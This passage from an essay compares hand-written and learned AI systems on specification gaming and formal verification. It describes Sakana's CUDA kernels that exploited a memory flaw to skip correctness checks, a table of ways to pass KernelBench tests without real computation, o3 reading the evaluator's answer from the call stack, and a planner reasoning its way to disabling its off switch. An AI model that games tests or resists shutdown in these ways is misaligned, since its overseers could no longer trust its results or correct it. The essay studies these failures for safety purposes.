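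The remedy was to configure such orders a second time without the components that depended on missing parts. Adding this step took less than a month of one person's work and about 50 new rules, with almost no change to the old ones. This supports the view that readable rules are easy to extend. But McDermott also found that piecemeal additions made the rule base convoluted. When he and three colleagues rewrote it in a newer version of its language, they replaced about 750 rules with 500, even though the new program could do more.

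Developers outside Digital had the same difficulty. *Tool Support for Finding and Preventing Faults in Rule Bases* (Zacharias, 2008) starts from the contradiction that rule bases seem simple to create but prove hard to debug. Zacharias studied the problem through a survey of developers, experiments and three development projects.

XCON had no score to game, but its history is relevant because an exploit can also depend on several readable parts at once. The lifeboat tactic in Eurisko's tournament combined the rules for hitting small ships, withdrawing damaged ones and repairing them. The publisher had printed all these rules. The organisers had presumably read them, but banned repairs only after the tactic appeared.

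### Search with a language model as the proposer

Some recent search systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, use a language model to write programs and a hand-written evaluator to choose among them. Like Eurisko, these systems propose candidates, test them and build on those that do well. People can read the candidates and the evaluator, but the component that proposes candidates is a trained network.

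They are therefore mixed systems. Their failures provide evidence about whether readable candidates and a readable score help people notice gaming, but not about AI written entirely by people.

#### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The company Sakana AI released a system of this kind in February 2025, which Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe. Its purpose was to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in neural networks. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. The system worked as follows:

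1. A language model translated an operation from PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, into a CUDA kernel.
2. The evaluator ran the kernel, compared its output with PyTorch's and measured its speed.
3. The system gave several language models up to five kernels that had passed, arranged from slowest to fastest, and asked for improvements.
4. It repeated the second and third steps and kept the fastest kernel that passed.

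The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 neural network operations. Lange and colleagues reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of them, with a median speedup of 1.52 times for those. They published an archive of 30,615 kernels, of which 17,481 passed the correctness test.

The search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some of those kernels avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compares this to a pupil marking their own homework. A kernel that avoids the check doesn't have to compute anything useful, so it can be extremely fast. This is close to evaluator tampering and resembles the GenProg patches that interfered with the script testing them.

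A Twitter user outside the company, main_horse, helped identify the exploit by testing the published kernels. Lange and colleagues had already checked their best kernels on a range of inputs and looked for exploitative or trivial code. Their paper is dated 20 February, and a 24 February update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company admitting the problem. The code had therefore been public for only about four days by then.

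The search could also have spread the exploit, because the language models would have received a kernel with a falsely high recorded speed as the best solution so far, placed last in their list of examples. H59, the Eurisko heuristic that took credit for other rules' discoveries, could have spread in a similar way.

#### Loopholes in the tasks

There were other problems besides the memory exploit. Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a revised version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. The average speedup over PyTorch was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with loopholes, which removed more than three quarters of the apparent gain. Some kernels that passed all the tests had false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

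METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found problems in about 40 of the 250 KernelBench tasks before Sakana's February release. The February paper cites METR's filtered set but uses the original tasks, to keep its results comparable with KernelBench's own.

The weaknesses are simple to describe, and a short program can exploit each of them. The last one in the table comes from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which lists the tricks KernelBench's makers had seen and revises their tests.

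| Weakness in the task or test | Program that can pass |
|---|---|
| All the correct answers are tiny numbers | One that returns zeros |
| The answer hardly varies between test inputs | One that returns a stored answer |
| One step of the calculation does not affect the result | One that skips the step |
| The test uses only one size of input | One that works only for that size |
| The test accepts calls to existing library routines | One that calls PyTorch instead of providing a new kernel |

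In the first row, suppose the evaluator accepts errors of up to 0.00001 and every correct answer is 0.000004. A program that returns zeros is wrong by 0.000004 each time, so it passes without calculating anything.

A program can achieve a huge speedup without cheating. The February paper reported a speedup of at least 50 times for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, but if one of them is diagonal, a program that ignores the zeros needs only a million. If the PyTorch version did the full calculation, a very large speedup would be legitimate, though it would mainly reflect that version's inefficiency. Reading the code can show whether a program used this shortcut or cheated, which can't be determined from the speedup alone.

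#### The new tests

Lange and colleagues responded with a new test system, robust-kbench. It varies the starting conditions so that stored answers fail, tests more than one input configuration, and measures running time in several ways. Under these tests, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's.

The new system still measured speed on a single configuration while optimising a kernel. When the researchers later tried other input sizes, kernels for two of the simpler operations lost some of their advantage, while those for a more complex one kept it. The search had again done best on what the score measured. This failure was milder than skipping the correctness check, since a kernel that is fast for only one input size can still be useful to someone who needs that size.

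#### A second look in 2026

Other researchers returned to Sakana's archive in March 2026. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest kernel in the archive that Sakana had recorded as correct and ran an automated detector on it. If the detector classed the kernel as gaming, or as only calling PyTorch, they rejected it and tried the next fastest, until a kernel passed or none remained.

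More than a year after Sakana's search had ended, they screened its results by a standard that Sakana had not used. They needed only the stored code and did not run any of the kernels. They applied a similar filter to their own kernels, so they had evidently come to treat gaming as a routine hazard of this type of search.

### What readable code makes easier

All these cases suggest that readable code helps once somebody suspects a problem. An outsider could investigate Sakana's claims because the company had published the kernels. The exploit was in specific lines of programs that anyone could inspect or rerun. Lenat, by contrast, could read the rule H59 but had to monitor it while Eurisko ran before he understood its high rating.

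The repair can also permanently block one way of gaming the objective. Suppose a kernel passes by reading the correct answer from memory it shares with the evaluator. If the programmers compute the answer on a separate machine that the kernel cannot reach, no future kernel can use that route, whichever language model wrote it. The programmers do not need to find every program that used the trick or stop models from proposing it.

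Training a model to avoid the trick would give less assurance. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, asked to write a fast kernel, instead wrote a program that traced back through the chain of function calls to the evaluator, found the correct answer there and returned it. A reader can see exactly what this program does, but not what else o3 might try if the answer were out of reach, because that depends on the model's weights. METR found that recent models also modified tests and scoring code.

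People can therefore repair the readable part of such a system more confidently than the rest. If people wrote the whole system, they could also inspect the code that proposes candidates. GenProg's proposer is simple and only deletes and copies statements, so they could list every type of change it might make. They would still have to work out which combinations of changes would pass the tests without fixing the bug.

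### What readable code leaves difficult

#### Someone has to suspect the result

People rarely check code for exploits without a reason to. Lenat looked closely at H59 because its rating was near the maximum. A cheat that produced a 1.6x speedup, in a collection with a median of 1.52x, would attract much less attention than one that produced a 100x speedup.

People can use physical limits to find suspicious results without reading any code. If a task requires a processor to read 3 gigabytes of data and the processor can read at most 3,000 gigabytes a second, no kernel that reads all the data can finish in less than a thousandth of a second. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab provides a guideline for checking whether speed claims make sense. This kind of check catches impossible results, but it misses a kernel that games the task and still produces a plausible time.

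The reader also needs the right skills. Lange and colleagues say engineers who can write efficient CUDA kernels are rare and in high demand, which is one reason for automating the work. A company without such engineers also has no one who can check the results. Digital had a similar problem with XCON. According to Polit, the company's staff needed about a year and much help from Carnegie-Mellon before they could maintain the program themselves, and it had only about 1,000 rules at that stage.

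#### A repair closes one gap

Gaming can move from one loophole to another, as it did at Sakana. The February exploit avoided the correctness check, while the loopholes that Lange and colleagues reported in September were in the tasks. Under the improved tests, some kernels were fast only for the input size used to select them. Eurisko won a second tournament even after the organisers had banned repairs.

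A repair can also introduce a new gap. Suppose an evaluator starts to measure each kernel's speed on 20 input sizes instead of one and scores it by the average speedup over PyTorch. A kernel that runs at 40 times PyTorch's speed on one size and 0.9 times its speed on the other 19 would score (40 + 19 × 0.9) / 20, or about 2.9. A kernel that is twice as fast as PyTorch on every size would score only 2.0. Using the median would remove this problem but ignore bad performance on up to nine of the 20 sizes.

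Each repair still removes some exploits, and in Sakana's case the later exploits did less harm than the first. How long the repairs take depends on how many gaps remain and whether the search finds them before the evaluator's developers do. A formal proof can close a whole class of gaps at once, but only for properties the developers remembered to specify.

#### Readers fall behind

Reading the 17,481 kernels that passed Sakana's test would take one person about 2,900 hours at ten minutes each, or 73 40-hour weeks. Checking only the fastest kernel for each task would reduce this to at most 250 kernels, or roughly a week's work. This is sensible if only the fastest kernels matter, but the search also learns from the others.

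Lange and colleagues hoped that other developers would use the archive to train open models. If it still contained cheating kernels labelled as correct, a model trained on it could learn to produce similar exploits. That tendency would be stored in the network's weights, where it would be much harder to find than an exploit in readable code.

The obvious response is to have language models read the code. Lange and colleagues tuned three language-model verifiers, each to detect a different type of error in kernels before hardware testing. On sets of 30 kernels, half correct and half not, the verifiers were right 82 per cent of the time for compilation errors, 80 per cent for memory errors and 73 per cent for wrong numerical results. They saved time by filtering out bad kernels, and the hardware tests caught many of the errors they missed.

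The same accuracy would be less useful for finding rare cheats. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 17,481 kernels game the test, and that a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of both the legitimate kernels and the cheats.

| Kernels | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 175 | 140 | 35 |
| Honest | 17,306 | 3,461 | 13,845 |

People would then have to read about 3,600 kernels, of which only one in 26 would be a cheat, and they would still miss another 35 cheats. A second, independent check would help, but two models trained on similar data might miss the same tricks.

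Purpose-built judges may do better. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave programming tasks to language-model agents and compared three ways to detect gaming: hidden tests, checks for edits to the test files, and a language model that judged the agent's work. They verified all three against human review. The language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

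*EvilGenie* identifies nine ambiguous problems. For example, a description may allow several answers while the tests accept only one. In some of these problems, the expected answer is arbitrary, so an agent can hardly pass without copying it into the program or changing the test. Agents gamed the ambiguous problems much more often than the others. People can disagree about what an agent should do when the test is wrong, so even a judge that reads the code perfectly would need someone to decide that question.

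With a learned judge, people could still read the kernels and the judge's instructions, but not how the judge reached its verdict. If the search also included that verdict in its score, it would start to favour kernels that fooled the judge.

### How to compare detection times

If readable systems make gaming easier to correct, people should detect and repair it sooner in those systems than in learned ones. A fair test would separately measure the time from the first exploit to the first suspicion, from suspicion to a correct explanation, and from explanation to a working repair. The cases suggest that readable code shortens the second and third periods, but there is much less reason to think it shortens the first.

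Researchers could test this by planting the same fault in the score used by two systems, a hand-written search and a neural network trained on that score. For example, both could plan delivery routes on a map that wrongly includes a path through a park. Reviewers would receive either the search code or the network's weights, along with the same records of routes. The researchers would tell half of the reviewers that something was wrong and ask the other half only to approve the system for use. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the delay came from a lack of suspicion.

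The results would have to include exploits that nobody found. Suppose reviewers found 18 of 20 exploits in the readable systems, averaging three hours each, and 5 of 20 in the learned systems, averaging two hours each. Comparing only the successful searches would make the learned systems look easier to check, even though reviewers missed three quarters of the exploits in them. The researchers should record an undetected exploit as one that would take longer to find than the study lasted.

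They would also have to match the systems by ability. If the network exploited the path in more varied ways than the planner, detection might take longer because of that variety rather than because the network lacks readable code. The study should also use readable systems of several sizes, since findings from a planner with 200 lines of code would not reliably apply to one with 6,200 rules.

The existing evidence covers only parts of this comparison. *EvilGenie* measures how well different methods detect gaming, not how quickly, and it tests only learned agents. Sakana's admission came at most about four days after publication, but the exploit must have arisen earlier, while the company was running its search. Lenat gives no dates for the discovery of H59. Somebody eventually noticed the gaming in all of these cases, so they are no guide to how often readable exploits escape notice.

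## The case for and against hand-engineering as a way out of misalignment

If a team could hand-write a general-purpose AI system as capable as the best trained ones, the failures that require a learned objective would disappear, unless a search over programs reintroduced them. The system's owners could find the objective in the code and change it. They could also put checks in a separate program that the system has no permission to alter, as Lenat eventually did with part of Eurisko.

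Most of the researchers who have developed this case furthest want people to write, or at least approve, the parts of the system that determine whether an action is acceptable, and would leave much of the rest to machine learning.

### Code that comes with a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, because even a very intelligent system cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Their proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Each program comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification, and the computer runs the program only if the proof passes a check.

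A proof is easy to check even though it can be very hard to find. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore read the checker themselves and rely on it, even if an untrusted AI system wrote both the program and its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI systems discover algorithms and write code and proofs, but not write the checker. People would control the specification, and AI would help them make it complete.

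They expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. They think networks learn better than other software but have no special advantage once training is over. Another AI system could extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

Such code might be readable, but it would not be handwritten, and it could preserve an objective the network learned in training. If the network had learned to avoid traffic lights when its trainers wanted fast deliveries, a faithful translation would avoid traffic lights too. The proof would rule out this behaviour only if the specification prohibited it.

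Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI system may find it. This argument applies to a formal description of the computer, but a real computer can also fail in ways the description leaves out.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

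Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group this proposal with several similar ones. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, has a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
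- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that holds if the world model is right.

For example, suppose a driverless van crosses a yard at 5 metres a second. It takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops after 1.2 seconds, having travelled 3.5 metres. Under the specification, the moving van must never touch a pedestrian. Nobody can predict where a pedestrian will walk, but the world model can allow for any movement at up to 3 metres a second, which could take a person 3.6 metres in 1.2 seconds. The verifier can therefore prove that the van meets the specification if it starts to stop whenever someone comes within 7.1 metres.

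Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people this way, as a set of possible behaviours, without trying to predict which will occur. But a child on a bicycle at 6 metres a second would cover 7.2 metres, so the van would need 10.7 metres of clearance. The proof would still be valid for a yard without bicycles.

They give a simple formula for errors of this kind. If the world model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe for n steps has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of actually being safe. With an error rate of one in 10,000, that is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps but 37 per cent over 10,000. These figures are minimums, because an error in the model does not always lead to harm.

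Their approach does not depend on how the AI system inside it was made, so that system could be a neural network that nobody understands. They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in such a system. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Outsiders could also read and challenge the specification, which they cannot do with an objective hidden in a network's weights.

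### Cyc and reasoning that people can audit

After Eurisko, Lenat spent decades on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a formal language. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, list 16 desiderata for future AI and argue that language models produce plausible answers that are not necessarily correct. Cyc deduces its answers from explicit facts and rules of thumb, so it can provide every step of its reasoning, and an auditor can trace the source of each piece of knowledge. Lenat and Marcus think any trustworthy general AI will have to combine Cyc's approach with language models.

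The case for hand-engineering is more about whether a system's conclusions are correct than about what it tries to achieve. An auditor of Dantzig's diet program could have found the false entry that listed vinegar as containing no water. The recommendation of 200 bouillon cubes would have been harder to fault, because the program derived it correctly from his definition of fullness.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to test the claims made about Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company, Cycorp, as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed and proprietary.

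### What the UK's Safeguarded AI programme has delivered

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes to do.

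Much of this plan has changed. Dalrymple explains the first change in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). After replacing him as director, Nora Ammann wrote a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), which covers the later changes.

| Original plan | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop specialised machine learning | Cancelled in 2025, with the money moved to verification tools | General AI models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities |
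| A second round of projects in physical industries | Dropped in favour of cybersecurity | Frontier AI had advanced faster than projected, and high-risk models had become openly available |
| International agreement on gatekeepers | Replaced by a focus on making society more resilient | Timely agreement had become less likely |

By late 2026 the programme had produced mostly research, partial tools and new grants. More than 20 teams had received funding to develop mathematical languages for world models and specifications. The main toolkit was still under construction, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA had also committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting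 code on millions of Android devices. A further call, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

None of the results that ARIA lists is a working gatekeeper for a powerful AI system. That is weak evidence against the idea, since the programme has more than a year left and changed course mainly because AI advanced so quickly. Ammann also cites an encouraging precedent from an earlier American programme, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

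Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train models with these tools. He expects a proof checker to be much harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case, though only for the conditions in the specification.

### Everything has to be written down

In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be far from its centre. The machine fulfils the request by making the building explode, which throws her body far away. The user could add that she must be alive, but would then have to exclude terrible injuries, harm to the neighbours and much else. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality.

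A long list is easy to get wrong even if each item is simple. Suppose a safe specification needs 50 conditions and the people writing it have a 98 per cent chance of remembering each one. If these chances are independent, they will write a complete list only 36 per cent of the time. If a second, equally skilled team worked separately and added whatever the first had missed, the figure would rise to 98 per cent. But two teams will often forget the same conditions, because the same things seem too obvious to mention. Dantzig's nutritional requirements had no upper limit on salt because it had seemed too obvious to mention.

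Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications for open-ended tasks are very difficult to write, and that a rough substitute for "harm" may fail when a strong optimiser exploits it. Their best reply is that many useful specifications are narrow. Engineers can specify that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, and this requires no definition of harm. They can also specify the behaviour of a whole vehicle, such as keeping clear of obstacles, without defining what it means for its camera software to recognise every object correctly.

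They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. AI systems could reduce the work of writing one by proposing drafts or finding situations in which two drafts give different results. An author who saw the bouillon menu beside an ordinary one would notice the missing salt limit at once.

#### Concepts that a system learns from people

Learned systems reduce the burden in a different way. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing has learned much of what people mean by "food", "safe" or "rescue". Someone who asks it for a filling diet does not have to rule out 500 gallons of vinegar. A hand-written objective would have to exclude this explicitly, along with everything else people normally leave unsaid.

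Dalrymple and colleagues include hand-written specifications in their scheme, which ranks types of specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for a few tractable properties. At level 4, people write the top-level logic and neural networks supply the meaning of concepts that are hard to define. Level 6 covers hand-written specifications for comprehensive safety, and level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context.

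Defenders of hand-engineering can answer that a system may understand a concept without pursuing it. A trained model could know what people mean by "rescue" and still have acquired some other goal. Designers who borrow learned concepts have less to specify by hand, but their system's search can then exploit the network's mistakes, as the delivery robot's search did with pedestrians. They can specify simple properties, such as a speed limit, without borrowing a learned concept.

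### Drives that do not depend on training

Even a system with no learned objective might resist its owners. In his 2008 paper on basic AI drives, Omohundro argued that sufficiently capable systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals, because doing so helps them achieve those goals. One of his examples is a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off, since it cannot win games while off.

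The same reasoning applies to a hand-written planner. Suppose it has 40 parcels to deliver, and there is a 30 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off at midday, when it has delivered 20. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34 parcels. Disabling the switch takes as long as one delivery, which leaves time for 39. A planner that maximises expected deliveries will therefore disable the switch, even though its author wrote nothing about survival.

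As with deceiving programmers, this can happen only if the planner's model is broad enough, which here means that it includes the switch and some way to disable it. A designer could keep the switch out of a delivery planner's model, but this would be much harder with a network that had learned about switches from the internet. This is an advantage of hand-engineering for narrow tasks, though a general-purpose system would probably need to know about switches.

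Another remedy is to limit the goal. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that further optimization gains nothing. If the planner needs an expected total of only 30 parcels, it can meet that goal whether or not it disables the switch, so the designer would still have to forbid disabling it.

In later work, Omohundro and Tegmark propose proof as the way to counteract these drives. A verifier might well prove that the planner never touches its switch, but the specification would need further conditions to stop the planner from locking the operators out of the building or persuading them to leave. The drives therefore add to what the people writing the specification have to foresee.

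### Proofs about an incompletely known world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain faults in the program but could not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

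Living things are even harder to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that checks whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. Dickson points out that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while the human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, researchers would need detailed measurements of a real body to start from.

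One commenter on the post considers this unfair because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much narrower checks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A check against a list of known pathogens would not require a simulated body, but it would also not detect a new pathogen, which is one of the dangers that worry Dickson.

Omohundro replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers do not have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another participant agreed that this could work for a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors in opposite directions. Proving that the program is harmless to everything else is harder. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, and the specification would have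 to describe that server to rule this out.

Omohundro responded that his aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, which is easier to defend than a claim to have made the AI itself safe. When a participant objected that a hostile AI could build what it needed outside the protected infrastructure, he agreed that hidden systems could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, so they depend on worldwide cooperation. In the revised plan, Ammann had already become less hopeful about agreement on the more modest gatekeeper.

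#### Whether proof is possible in principle

Other critics doubt that an advanced AI system can be proven safe at all. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that the only provably safe designs would need an infeasible amount of computing power. He adds that a proof based on today's physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to such arguments that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, but it also implies that the guarantee is only as reliable as the model.

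Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through rules has fundamental limits. The argument includes a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Practical cases may still be solvable. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the basic problem in propositional logic is also NP-complete, yet chip designers routinely use programs that solve it.

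*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other AI safety work. It also predicts that systems restricted to verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI. Anyone who assumes that hand-engineered systems can match trained ones sets this prediction aside, and many of their opponents would not accept that assumption.

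### How much the historical cases can settle

The historical cases are few, and people remember them because they are striking, whereas few people write about a timetabling program that works well for 20 years. If 10,000 hand-built search programs had been in serious use and 20 were known to have gamed their objectives, the known rate would be 0.2 per cent. But if people had noticed and published only one case in 50, the true rate would be 10 per cent. The lower rate would support hand-engineering and the higher one would support its critics, but nobody knows the real numbers.

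One sound example, however unusual, refutes the claim that written objectives always prevent gaming, so selection bias in the anecdotes matters less when testing that claim. Defenders of hand-engineering have a better case if they claim only that gaming would be rare or easy to correct, because the anecdotes don't show how often it happens.

GenProg's published patches and the maze tests of Majumdar and colleagues are harder to dismiss as curiosities than the other cases because they come from systematic studies. A good critic would reply that both involve specifications with known weaknesses, and that Majumdar and colleagues removed the problem by changing the algorithm.

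Most of the programs were also weak optimisers by modern standards. This favours the critics, because a stronger search would probably have found more loopholes in the same scores. Tegmark and Omohundro could answer that better AI would also help people write specifications and find proofs, and that a valid proof holds however clever the system is. None of the programs was capable of deception or of resisting shutdown, so they provide little evidence about either for both sides.

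The programs worked in closed domains, such as a game with a printed rulebook or a table of foods. This too seems to support the critics, because authors who left gaps in a score for 500 foods should expect to leave more in a score for a city. But the stakes in most of these cases were low, and the authors spent little effort on prevention. The worst result of Dantzig's diet, for example, was a bad cup of soup. Engineers who write safety specifications for aircraft or medical devices take far more care, so his experience may be a poor guide to theirs.

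The cases also lack a comparison group. Settling whether written objectives are safer than learned ones would require both kinds of system, with similar abilities, to attempt the same tasks. No trained system planned meals from the data Dantzig's program used, and Eurisko's opponents were human. The two programs' failures therefore don't show whether a learned system would have done better or worse.
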